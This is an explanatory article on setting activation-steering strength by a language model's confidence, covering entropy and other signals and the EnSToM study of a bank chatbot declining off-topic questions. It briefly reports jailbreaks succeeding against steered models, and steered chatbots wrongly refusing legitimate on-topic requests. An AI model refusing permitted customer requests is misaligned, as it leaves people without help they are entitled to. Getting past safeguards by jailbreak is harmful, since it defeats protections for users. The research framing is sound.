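# Uncertainty-gated steering: setting the strength of an intervention on a language model by the model's confidence

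## How steering works and why its strength might depend on confidence

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers have used it to make models refuse harmful requests, to reduce toxic language and to correct factual errors. The simplest form adds the same vector at the same strength on every input. But many inputs need no change, and steering that corrects one answer can introduce an error into another that was already right.

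Uncertainty-gated steering is meant to avoid that harm. It uses a gate, a rule that sets the steering strength from some signal, in this case the model's confidence. The gate usually leaves confident predictions alone and steers uncertain ones. Whether this works depends on how right and wrong answers are distributed across confidence levels and on how strong the steering is.

### Adding a vector to the residual stream

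A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. This list is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so later layers can still use what earlier ones added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

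To find a steering direction, one collects two sets of text that differ in the property of interest, runs both through the model and records the residual stream at a chosen layer. The direction is usually the mean of one set minus the mean of the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built a direction for refusal this way from 100 ordinary instructions. They followed each instruction with typical openings of a refusal or of a willing answer, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. (In place of the difference of means they took the line along which the examples vary most, but the purpose is the same.) During inference the update is

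h′ = h + αv

where h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and α is the steering strength. Since layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, the extra vector survives to the output, and the later layers also react to it on the way. Only the product αv matters. A strength of 2 in one experiment may therefore be a gentle push and in another a violent one, depending on how long the vector is.

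### Too little and too much

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of α mathematically in a simplified model, then checks the results on eleven language models. The simplified model assumes that a concept is a set of tokens, no token belongs to two concepts, each prompt contains only one concept, and training has reproduced the probabilities in the data exactly. Real models meet none of these conditions, so the paper's conclusions about them depend heavily on the experiments.

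As the steering strength α grows from zero, the probability of a typical token rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it, so at intermediate strengths the concept becomes more likely while the model still has a reasonable range of words to choose from. At higher strengths, the few tokens most closely tied to the steering direction dominate the output. The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve, so a very small α may have almost no noticeable effect.

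There is also a cost. Cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually came next, rises on both sides of α = 0. For small strengths the rise is

ΔCE ≈ ½ α² Σⱼ πⱼ Varⱼ(M)

where πⱼ is how often prompt j occurs. M measures, on a log scale, how much likelier a token is after texts with the concept than after texts without it, and the variance is over the tokens that could follow prompt j. The formula has no term in α alone, which means that on ordinary text even a little steering in either direction does some harm, though halving a small strength cuts the harm to a quarter.

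At very large α, the model stops responding to the prompt. Transformers normalise the stream before computing logits, so once αv is much larger than everything else in the stream, the output depends on v alone. A model steered this strongly towards "joy" favours words such as "happiness" and "laughter" whatever the question was. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the U-shaped curve in every model they tested. The S-shaped curve was less consistent, because with some concepts and layers, punctuation displaced words related to the concept over part of the range.

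The strength at which a token peaks varies from prompt to prompt, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues take this as a reason to choose α separately for each prompt. The variation doesn't show whether confidence is the right basis for choosing it.

### The same push on a sure answer and an unsure one

The case for setting strength by confidence is easiest to see in log-odds. If a model gives an option probability p, the option's log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at an even chance, positive above it and negative below. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) argue in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that steering adds a constant to a concept's log-odds, and that this constant is proportional to the steering strength. They tested this mainly by asking Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about personality traits. Their formula, which also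 accounts for the number of examples in the prompt, predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. However, it was fitted to averages over many questions and broke down at large strengths, so for a single input the constant shift is only a reasonable first approximation.

For example, a model might answer two questions correctly, one with probability 0.95 and the other with 0.55. The log-odds of these answers are 2.94 and 0.20. If steering lowers both by 1, the log-odds become 1.94 and −0.80, and the probabilities fall to about 0.87 and 0.31. If the model always picks the most likely option (greedy choice), it still gets the first question right but now gets the second wrong.

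Overturning the confident answer would take a push of more than 2.94. Under greedy choice, confident answers therefore need protection mainly when steering is strong. If the push is weak, switching it off on confident inputs changes almost none of the answers. Under sampling it has a small benefit, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.87 does mean a few more wrong draws. By the distortion formula, a small push also distorts the undecided prediction most, because with only two options the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about five times as large at 0.55 as at 0.95.

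Confidence also affects how easily steering can correct a wrong answer. A small push can easily flip a wrong answer that the model holds with confidence 0.55, but one held at 0.95 stays wrong unless the push is large. Weak steering therefore makes most of its corrections (wrong answers made right) and most of its damages (right answers made wrong) among the answers the model is unsure of. A gate that applies steering only to those answers allows both the corrections and the damages.

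A confidence gate can keep strong steering away from answers that are very likely to be right. Suppose the model is well calibrated, so that answers it gives with probability 0.95 are right 95% of the time. If steering flips 100 of those answers regardless of which are right, it corrects 5 and damages 95. Flipping 100 answers given with probability 0.55 corrects 45 and damages 55. Steering only the less confident answers therefore does much less harm, but it still slightly lowers accuracy. To raise accuracy, the steering direction has to carry information of its own and move wrong answers more readily than right ones.

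Uncertainty-gated steering also assumes that the model's confidence is well calibrated. Models make some of their errors with great confidence, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives as a main reason for wanting better measures of uncertainty. A method that steers only when the model is uncertain cannot correct these errors, even where steering might have worked.

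### Counting corrections and damages

The net gain of any steering method is its corrections minus its damages. In a hypothetical test, fixed-strength steering, which uses the same α on every input, corrects 60 answers and damages 50. A hard gate, which switches steering fully on or off, turns it on for 40% of the inputs, so its firing rate is 40%.

| Method | Firing rate | Corrections | Damages | Net |
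|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-strength steering | 100% | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Informative gate | 40% | 48 | 20 | +28 |
| Uninformative gate | 40% | 24 | 20 | +4 |

The informative gate loses 12 corrections but avoids 30 damages, so its net gain is 18 higher than that of fixed-strength steering. In general, a hard gate beats fixed-strength steering only if it prevents more damages than corrections. An uninformative gate that opens at random keeps, on average, 40% of the corrections and 40% of the damages, and therefore 40% of the net effect.

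The last row matters because a gate can outperform fixed-strength steering merely by steering less. If the direction had been a poor one, with 40 corrections and 50 damages, the net would have been −10. A random gate with the same firing rate would leave 16 corrections and 20 damages, for a net of −4. That is 6 answers better, though the gate uses no information about the inputs. To credit the signal, a fair evaluation needs a matched control, such as a random gate with the same firing rate. It should also compare the result with no steering, whose net is zero.

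The net effect of an intervention depends heavily on how many answers were already right. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each of 16 diseases was present in hospital discharge summaries. Their method is related to activation steering but shifts the logits of the two answer tokens instead of the activations. Gains and losses are counted the same way for both. The method corrected 17.7% of the wrong predictions and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong, for a net gain of 201 correct predictions. A prompt that asked for an objective evaluation corrected more of the errors, 20.5%, but produced a net loss of 83 because it made 3.6% of the right predictions wrong. The published rates and totals imply roughly seven right predictions for every wrong one, so damaging another 1% of the right answers cancels the gain from correcting another 7% of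 the wrong ones.

Sakib and colleagues also tried shifting every document by the same amount. The net effect was negative at every strength they tested, in both directions. Their own method decides how to treat each document by comparing the model's preference at an early layer with its preference at the last layer. It reinforces a preference that grows, pushes against a "yes" preference that fails to grow, and leaves the prediction alone if the two layers disagree. When they removed this selection and corrected every document, the share of correct "yes" predictions that were damaged rose from 0.1% to 6.4%.

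Damage also varies between models. In a study of models that choose among software tools, *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) found that steering broke 52 of 264 decisions in Phi-3.5-mini and none of 211 in Qwen3-8B. Correcting wrong decisions and sparing right ones turned out to be separate abilities, so a high correction rate is not evidence of safety. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tested steering on 512 arithmetic reasoning problems and found that steering at more points changed more outcomes, but the additional changes were mostly for the worse.

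Such a count covers only the questions in the test. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models stayed fluent and largely kept refusing plainly harmful requests, but became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A gate could produce a net gain on its benchmark and still fail to prevent this kind of damage.

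### Signals of confidence

The commonest signal is predictive entropy, which measures how far the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. If one token has all the probability, H is 0. If all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, H reaches its maximum, log V. With natural logarithms, the two-option examples above have entropies of 0.199 (for 0.95) and 0.688 (for 0.55). The maximum for two options is log 2, or about 0.693.

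Two simpler signals come from the same probabilities. The top probability is the probability of the most likely token, and the margin is its lead over the runner-up, which some methods compute from logits. With two options, entropy, top probability and margin all rank inputs in the same order, but with a whole vocabulary they can disagree. For example, one model might split its probability evenly between two tokens, while another puts 0.50 on one token and 0.01 on each of fifty others. Both have a top probability of 0.50, but the even split is less certain by margin (0 against 0.49) and more certain by entropy (0.69 against 2.65). The choice of signal may therefore change which inputs are steered.

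All three share a weakness in open-ended text. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", and its entropy will be high even though the answer is not in doubt. Measuring disagreement between samples avoids this problem. In the version Gillis and Trappenberg describe as semantic entropy, one draws several answers to the same question, groups those that entail each other and computes the entropy over the groups. Ten different phrasings of one answer then count as complete agreement. However, the model must generate several answers before the gate can set a strength, which makes the method awkward for steering token by token.

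Distance from familiar activations measures something else: how far the current input lies from a reference set. The Mahalanobis distance is a standard choice,

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ and Σ are here the mean and covariance of the reference activations. Dividing by the covariance makes a given step count for more in directions where familiar inputs hardly vary. Gates usually use distance the opposite way round from entropy. High entropy is a reason to steer more, because the model is undecided. A large distance is a reason to steer less, because nobody derived the direction from inputs like this one. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), which uses a different distance score, weakens steering on unfamiliar prompts and switches it off when the score exceeds every score in the reference set.

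A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether its next answer will be wrong. Unlike entropy, a probe needs labelled examples, but it may catch confident errors if the activations contain some trace of them. Researchers often evaluate probes and other signals by AUC, the probability that a signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

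Steering can harm only right answers and fix only wrong ones, so a perfect predictor of errors would make a perfect gate. An imperfect predictor is harder to judge from its AUC, because its value as a gate depends on how well it separates right from wrong among the answers that steering would flip. Its AUC can be high because of easy questions that the model answers confidently and that steering would never have changed.

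Gillis and Trappenberg warn that researchers have mostly validated uncertainty scores for language models by checking that they correlate with errors, and that such scores, including most of these measures, have no guarantee that holds when the model, prompt or domain changes. A threshold that works on one set of questions may work poorly on another.

### From a signal to a strength

A gate can measure confidence once per input or again at every token. Measuring once is natural for multiple-choice questions, where a single token settles the answer. For longer answers, the values for individual tokens have to be combined, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the mean and the maximum of the token entropies as options. These can differ widely. For example, a fifty-word answer with a single doubtful date has a low mean and a high maximum.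 Another option is to compute the entropy over possible complete answers. Longer answers have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so some methods that *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) reviews adjust for length.

Reading the model's confidence at each token lets a gate steer only where the model is uncertain, such as at a date, without steering the rest of the sentence. However, the entropy of a token's distribution is known only after the computation that steering would change. One can run the model twice, or use the entropy from the previous step, as *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does. Token-level gates are also harder to evaluate, because one changed word affects everything after it and each gate therefore needs its own run. With a hard gate on whole inputs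 and greedy decoding, each answer is either the steered or the unsteered one, so two runs are enough to calculate the net gain of any such gate.

A soft gate scales the steering strength with the model's uncertainty, whereas a hard gate switches steering on or off. In the earlier example of answers at 0.95 and 0.55, a fixed push of 4 in the wrong direction flips both. A soft gate can multiply that push by the entropy as a share of its maximum, which is 0.29 for the confident answer and 0.99 for the unsure one. The confident answer then receives a push of only about 1.15 and stays right at 0.86, while the unsure one still flips. Some designs apply this scaling to refusal in a service chatbot, and *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) uses entropy to cap the strength at each token when a model describes an image.

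The two kinds of gate can also work together. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) steers a chain of reasoning only at transitions whose entropy H exceeds a threshold τ, and then sets the strength by

α = α_min + (1 − α_min) · (F(H) − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ))

where F(H) is the share of transitions with entropy below H. If the threshold sits at the 80th percentile and α_min is 0.3, a transition at the 90th percentile gets a strength of 0.65. Without the rescaling, every transition that passed the threshold would receive a strength between 0.8 and 1, and the soft part of the gate would hardly matter.

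Other gates depend on the input's content rather than the model's confidence. Conditional activation steering (CAST), from Lee and colleagues, compares the activations with a vector for a category of prompt and adds the refusal direction only if the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, this raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, and of harmless ones only from 1.0% to 2.4%. However, *AlphaSteer* (2025) found that mathematics problems also triggered the gate, and accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks fell to zero. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), by Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), uses a soft gate that sets the strength at each token by a probe's estimate that the content is unwanted. On Qwen 2.5 7B, difference-of-means steering cut toxic output from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding the gate cut it to 9.8% within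 the same limits on lost fluency and accuracy.

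## Keeping a service chatbot on topic

A bank's chatbot should help a customer order cheques and decline to discuss the history of the Federal Reserve. Small language models are bad at declining. In *EnSToM*, Suh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023, a detailed description of its job at a bank. The model still refused only 28% of off-topic questions, though it properly answered 94% of on-topic ones.

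Fixed-strength steering towards refusal raised the share of off-topic questions refused to 80%, but cut the share of on-topic questions answered to 70%. In one example, a customer ordering cheques asked how to add a chequebook cover, and the steered model replied that it was just an AI assistant and couldn't help. EnSToM, short for entropy-scaled steering vectors for topic maintenance, is a soft gate meant to keep the extra off-topic refusals without losing the on-topic answers. It measures entropy once per question and sets one strength for the whole reply.

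Many larger models also have trouble declining off-topic questions. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots with 21 different jobs on off-topic questions, both plain and disguised to look on-topic. Llama 3.1 8B refused 25% of the plain questions and 2% of the disguised ones. Qwen-3 235B, an open model about thirty times as large, refused 99% of the plain ones but only 29% of the disguised ones. A few leading commercial models did much better. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, refused about 95% of both kinds and accepted 99.8% of on-topic questions.

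### From two tokens to a steering strength

The steering direction comes from 100 off-topic questions in banking conversations. For each question, GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, wrote one reply that declines and leads back to the topic, and one that answers. Two prompts per question list these replies as options A and B, in random order. One prompt ends with the letter of the refusal and the other with the letter of the answer. For each question, Suh and colleagues subtract the activations at the "answer" letter from those at the "refuse" letter, which gives a vector that points towards refusal. They rescale these vectors to the same length, so that no single question dominates, and average them.

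When a new question arrives, the model first generates two tokens. At layer 16 or 19 (of 32), the method takes the residual stream and converts it directly into logits, skipping the layers that remain. This shortcut is called the logit lens. The entropy of the resulting probabilities, averaged over the two tokens, is H. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, then turns H into a steering strength C:

C = C_max / (1 + exp(−αδ(H − t)))

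Here α is the steepness of the curve and not the steering strength, as it was above. The paper sets C_max to 1.5, α to 5 and the threshold t to 7.5. The sign δ is +1 or −1 and determines which side of the threshold gets the strong steering. For layer 16 it is −1, so low entropy means strong steering:

- At H = 7.0, the exponent is −2.5 and C = 1.5/1.082, or about 1.39.
- At H = 7.5, C is half the maximum, 0.75.
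- At H = 8.0, the exponent is +2.5 and C = 1.5/13.18, or about 0.11.

As entropy rises from about 7.06 to 7.94, the strength drops from 90% of its maximum to 10%. The gate is soft, but most inputs outside that band get nearly full steering or almost none. Finally, the method adds C times the direction to the residual stream at one layer between 13 and 16, and the model then generates its reply.

### Results on banking conversations

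The test questions come from the dataset in *CantTalkAboutThis*, which Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) built at NVIDIA. A language model wrote the job descriptions and conversations, then the questions meant to draw the chatbot off topic. Suh and colleagues used 550 off-topic and 550 on-topic questions from the banking part, and kept the 100 questions used to find the steering direction out of the test. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal or an answer.

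| Method | Direction added at layer | Off-topic refused | On-topic answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 0.282 | 0.938 | 0.610 |
| Fixed strength 1.5 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fixed strength 1.5 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Gate, entropy from layer 16 | 15 | 0.810 | 0.747 | 0.779 |
| Gate, entropy from layer 16 | 16 | 0.709 | 0.895 | 0.802 |
| Gate, entropy from layer 19 | 15 | 0.784 | 0.693 | 0.738 |
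| Gate, entropy from layer 19 | 16 | 0.749 | 0.818 | 0.784 |

The best overall setting reads entropy and steers at layer 16. Out of 550 questions of each kind, it adds about 235 refusals of off-topic questions and loses about 24 on-topic answers. Fixed-strength steering at the same layer adds about 285 refusals and loses about 131 answers. By the accounting of corrections and damages, the gate gives up 50 net corrections to avoid 107 net damages. (The published rates don't show how many individual replies changed in each direction.)

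Entropy from layer 19 worked less well. The model refused off-topic questions about as often, at rates of 0.749 to 0.793 across the four steering layers, but answered fewer on-topic questions, at rates of 0.644 to 0.818. Suh and colleagues attribute this to a greater overlap between the entropies of on-topic and off-topic questions at layer 19. They also used a threshold of 7.5 for both layers, although the entropies are distributed differently, so a threshold fitted to layer 19 might have narrowed the gap.

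"On-topic answered" is a weak measure of quality, because the judge could only label a reply as a refusal or an appropriate answer. When a customer wants to know their balance, one reply that the paper lists as exemplary asks for "your login information or your card details", which a bank is unlikely to want its chatbot to request.

The method also worked on Ministral-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, with entropy from layer 28 and a threshold of 3.0. Steering at layer 18 raised off-topic refusals from 0.25 to 0.63 and lowered on-topic answers from 0.98 to 0.91. The paper gives no fixed-strength result for this model, so it is unknown how much of the gain is due to the gate.

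### Would a weaker fixed strength do as well?

The gate steers less in total than the fixed strength of 1.5, so it should be compared with a matched control. The published figures let us calculate how a random hard gate would perform. To refuse 71% of off-topic questions, it would have to apply the full strength to about 82% of all questions, and on-topic answers would fall to about 0.74. The entropy gate kept them at 0.895, so entropy carries useful information about which questions to steer.

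A weaker push on every question is a harder rival, since halving the strength need not halve both effects. An appendix to Suh and colleagues' paper shows how often the gate chose each range of strengths:

| Strength C | Share of off-topic questions | Refused | Share of on-topic questions | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 10.9% | 0.533 | 45.8% | 0.968 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 6.5% | 0.417 | 14.0% | 0.922 |
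| 1.0 or more | 82.5% | 0.753 | 40.2% | 0.792 |

These shares put the average strength somewhere between 0.66 and 1.16, so the natural matched control is a fixed strength of about 0.9, which the paper doesn't include. Its appendix reports results for fixed strengths of 1, 3 and 5, but only on one question about the Federal Reserve. At 1 the model declined properly, at 3 it repeated the word "initials", and at 5 it produced only line breaks. This shows that strengths well above 1.5 are too high for the model, but not how a strength below 1.5 would affect the two rates.

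A comparison of seven steering directions gives some indirect evidence. The directions were built from different numbers of banking questions or from conversations about education, health and insurance, and all were tested on banking with and without the gate. The gate raised the average of the two rates by 4 to 9 percentage points with steering at layer 15, and by 0 to 5 points, with a mean of 2.5, at layer 16. The direction from education conversations gained nothing at layer 16, where fixed strength gave 0.78 and 0.81, the gate gave 0.67 and 0.92, and both average 0.795. Fixed-strength steering with this direction, which happened to do less damage, came within a point of the paper's best result.

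The gate generally helped most where fixed strength had damaged the most on-topic answers. This could happen because 1.5 was too strong for some directions and layers, but a good signal would produce the same pattern, since there was more damage to prevent in those cases.

Lei and colleagues searched for a good fixed strength, trying 13 values across the middle half of the layers. For a banking chatbot built on Ministral-8B, the best setting raised refusals of plain off-topic questions from 70% to 98% and left on-topic acceptance at 80%. On-topic acceptance did not fall in four of their six combinations of model and chatbot. These results are probably optimistic, because they are for the best setting found and the tests seem to have used only a few dozen questions of each kind. They also used a different direction, which contrasted the chatbot's instructions with an inverted version that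 told it to reject on-topic questions and accept the rest. Still, the result makes the missing fixed-strength baseline for Ministral more important, because a well-chosen fixed strength may sometimes avoid the damage a gate is meant to prevent.

The threshold raises a similar concern. Suh and colleagues say that they set it empirically, and they report a sweep:

- At thresholds of 2 and 4, almost no question has an entropy low enough to trigger steering. On-topic answers stay at 0.95 and off-topic refusals at 0.30 to 0.32.
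- At 7.5 and 8, the average reaches its best value of 0.80, with refusals between 0.71 and 0.76 and on-topic answers between 0.84 and 0.89.
- At 9, nearly every question gets strong steering, and on-topic answers fall to 0.72, close to the fixed-strength result.

Suh and colleagues probably chose the threshold on the same questions they used to score the method, since the figures at 7.5 match the main test results and the paper describes no separate validation set. This may not have inflated the result by much, because 7.5 and 8 do about equally well. A bank with a different model would have to find its own threshold, since the threshold changed from 7.5 to 3.0 for Ministral.

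### Uncertainty or type of question?

Most confidence gates steer more when entropy is high. The best version of EnSToM steers more when entropy is low, because at layer 16 off-topic questions have lower entropy than on-topic ones. At layer 19 the order flips, so δ has to change from −1 to +1 to keep steering off-topic questions more strongly. Suh and colleagues found the same pattern in all nine subject areas they examined, from banking to travel.

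They attribute the flip to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. They suggest that at layer 16, an off-topic question concentrates attention on its few unusual words, which favours a small set of tokens and lowers the entropy. An on-topic question fits the rest of the conversation, so attention spreads over more of it. In deeper layers, attention to the off-topic question also spreads out, and its entropy rises. This explanation is plausible and agrees with earlier work on the same model, but the paper includes no attention measurements to test it.

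Whatever the cause, H is hard to interpret as the model's uncertainty about its reply. If it were, the model would be surer about off-topic questions at layer 16 and less sure about them three layers later. The values are also very high. An entropy of 7.5 is equivalent to an even choice among about 1,800 tokens, while the opening of a chatbot's reply is usually fairly predictable. The layers after 16 still change the stream substantially before it represents an actual prediction, and the gate does not use the entropy of that final prediction.

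It is more natural to treat H as a detector of input type. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Lens*, provide independent evidence that entropy inside a model can work this way. They measured entropy at every layer while models continued a story, counted its words or extracted its main idea. They then classified each run by task, based on the runs with the most similar entropy values. The AUC was between 0.948 and 0.984 for six models. In some prompts they scrambled the story's words to check that the classifier detected the task and not just the wording. The method also distinguished poems, scientific texts and chat logs.

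EnSToM's detector is much cruder because it uses a single layer. The three ranges of strength in the table above imply an AUC of about 0.72 for telling off-topic questions from on-topic ones, and the exact entropies would probably give a slightly higher AUC. Ali and colleagues studied a task too different for a direct comparison, but their results suggest that a gate could do better by using several layers.

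Setting up the gate also resembles training a classifier. The developer needs labelled on-topic and off-topic examples to find a layer where their entropies differ and to choose the threshold and the sign. Lee and colleagues set up conditional activation steering in much the same way, searching over labelled prompts to pick the layer, the threshold and whether the gate opens above or below it. Their method detects the topic without using entropy. It can also refuse everything that isn't about legal advice, for example, which is the kind of rule a service chatbot needs. Suh and colleagues cite this work but don't compare the two methods, so it's unclear whether entropy has any advantage over a direct topic detector.

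Entropy could still contain some information about confidence beyond the type of question. One could test this by checking whether, among off-topic questions alone, entropy predicts which ones need steering. A result in the appendix hints that it does. The off-topic questions with the highest entropy received a strength below 0.5, yet the model refused 53% of them. Without steering, it refused 28% of all off-topic questions. Perhaps the model would have refused many of the high-entropy questions anyway. But there are only about 60 of them, and even weak steering may have caused some of the refusals.

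### Overlapping cases and subtler questions

Suh and colleagues concede that the gate can do the opposite of what they intended when a question falls where the two entropy distributions overlap. This is common for on-topic questions, 40% of which received a strength of 1.0 or more. The model still answered most of these, but they made up about three quarters of the on-topic questions it failed to answer. A better detector could prevent many of these failures.

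It would help less with the off-topic questions. For about 70% of those that the model wrongly answered, the gate had correctly applied strong steering, but the model answered anyway. Fixing these cases would require a better steering direction or a different kind of intervention.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In one test conversation, a customer applying for a personal loan asks how banks calculate credit scores. The dataset counts this as off-topic, and the paper lists the model's helpful answer as a fault, but many banks would probably consider the question on topic.

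The machine-written off-topic questions used to test the gate may be easier to detect than those real customers ask. Sreedhar and colleagues found that two thirds of the machine-written questions strayed completely from the main subject, compared with one third of those written by human experts. A subtle question might ask about beaches near Miami just after the chatbot has confirmed a flight there. Mixtral-Instruct, an open model from Mistral, caught 47% of the machine-written questions and only 5% of the human-written ones. If off-topic questions have low entropy at layer 16 because they clash with the conversation, subtle ones should be harder for the gate to detect too. Suh and colleagues didn't test the gate on the human-written set.

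Where training is possible, it seems to work better than the gate. Sreedhar and colleagues trained a 43-billion-parameter model on conversations from other subject areas. On machine-written banking questions, it refused 99% of the off-topic ones and answered more than 99% of the on-topic ones. When people wrote the questions, it refused 75% of the off-topic ones. These results are only roughly comparable with EnSToM's, because replies were scored by looking for standard refusal phrases and the model was about six times the size of Llama-2-7B. EnSToM takes less work to set up. With a direction from only ten questions, the gate still refused 67% of off-topic questions and answered 90% of on-topic ones.

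Adding a reminder to the prompt takes even less effort. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each question telling the model to forget the text above and focus on its original instructions. In Llama 3.3 70B, this raised refusals of disguised off-topic questions from 4% to 85% and lowered acceptance of on-topic questions only from 99.6% to 98.3%. But the reminder isn't a safe default, because it halved on-topic acceptance in Google's Gemma 3 27B, from 74% to 37%.

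### The jailbreak idea

Suh and colleagues also considered using the gate against jailbreaks. They gave Ministral-8B harmful and harmless requests in the same well-known jailbreak template. Entropy at layer 33 differed between the two groups, which suggested that it could be used to gate steering. However, most of the attacks succeeded, and steering towards refusal did not stop them. A gate only controls when a direction is applied, so it could not make this one effective, and the paper reports no gated results for this task.

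Later work has continued with the detection half of the idea. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses token-to-token changes in entropy at several depths to detect jailbreaks in a single pass through the model. *TERM* (2026) uses a related measure, the entropy of attention, to compare harmful and harmless requests in ten models. The layers that separated them best varied with both the model and the pair of datasets. The separation weakened when ordinary instructions replaced school mathematics problems as the harmless examples, presumably because part of the original difference had come from the mathematics. An entropy gap between one harmful set and one harmless set, such as the one at layer 33 in Ministral, may therefore shrink when the harmless requests change.

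Other recent methods for selective refusal detect harmful input more directly. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several, including SafeSwitch and AdaSteer. SafeSwitch uses a probe on the model's internal states to decide when to turn on refusal. AdaSteer sets the steering strength from the activations' position along two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal.

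## Answering factual questions: a gate that mostly lost to fixed strength

EnSToM's entropy seemed to reflect the type of question more than the model's doubt about its reply. Factual questions test a confidence gate more directly, because each answer is right or wrong and the model may be unsure which. In a master's thesis from the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, *Preemptive Hallucination Control in LLMs Using Representation Engineering with Uncertainty Aware Steering*, Obule (2026) tried three confidence signals on such questions and compared each with fixed-strength steering.

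The method, Uncertainty-Aware Scaling, is a soft gate that sets the steering strength for each token of an answer. It steers towards truthfulness, and more strongly where the model is less certain. On a test of common misconceptions, it scored below fixed strength with three of the four models and slightly above it with the fourth. The models are small, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and date from 2023 or early 2024. The thesis reports a single run for each setting, and many of the differences in score come from only a few questions.

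### The direction and the gated layers

The steering direction follows *Representation Engineering* (2023), which took the difference between a model's activations when prompted for a truthful answer and when prompted for an untruthful one. This difference can be computed from other text, giving a reading vector that stays the same for every input, or from the input itself, giving a contrast vector that takes more than three times the computation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the reading vector raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 31.0% to 34.1%, and the contrast vector raised it to 47.9%.

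Obule describes the direction as the same for all inputs, but the thesis's formula has a separate vector for each token. The thesis's fixed-strength accuracy was 43.0%, compared with 34.1% for the reading vector on the same model, so the experiments probably used something close to the contrast vector. If so, the baseline already steered some tokens more strongly than others, even with a constant α, because a contrast vector is longer where the two prompts lead to very different activations. That would leave less for a gate to improve.

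In the 7B models, steering acts at eight of the 32 layers, every third one from layer 8 to layer 29. The gate controls only the last two, layers 26 and 29, and the other six keep the fixed strength. In the 13B model, the gate controls the last two of ten steered layers. Obule chose this split because late layers have the most influence on which token the model picks, and because gating all eight risked making the text less fluent.

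These two layers probably have a disproportionate effect. In Llama-2-7B, the distance between truthful and untruthful activations grew from 13.4 at layer 8 to 38.8 at layer 29. If Obule added the differences at full length, layers 26 and 29 accounted for 38% of the total length added under fixed-strength steering.

### Three signals of uncertainty

The first signal is predictive entropy, divided by its maximum, log V, so that it lies between 0 and 1.

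The second is the Mahalanobis distance from a reference set of activations. Suppose the reference activations vary along two directions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A step of 2 along the first direction gives a distance of 1, and the same step along the second gives a distance of 4. Obule computed one distance for the whole answer and used it for every token. A greater distance meant more steering, the reverse of the usual practice.

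Earlier results gave reason to doubt this version of the signal. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) found that whole-answer distances ranked the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B about as well as chance on most datasets. Measuring the distance for each token and then averaging worked better, especially when the reference set contained only tokens from good answers.

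The third signal is based on attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which work independently. In a separate paper, *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) noticed that a few heads usually give a lot of weight to the previous token, and that this weight drops when the model gets a fact wrong. For example, when asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, Llama 3.1 8B said a falcon (the right answer is gloves and a dagger), and in one head of layer 29 the weight fell sharply at the word "falcon".

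Their score, called RAUQ, combines the probability pᵢ of the current token, the attention weight aᵢ on the previous token and the confidence cᵢ₋₁ in that previous token:

cᵢ = w pᵢ + (1 − w) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁

With w = 0.2, a token probability of 0.6 and a previous confidence of 0.8, an attention weight of 0.7 gives a confidence of 0.57. If the attention weight drops to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.18, even though the token probability is the same. Because each confidence value is used to calculate the next, low confidence in one token lowers confidence in the tokens that depend on it.

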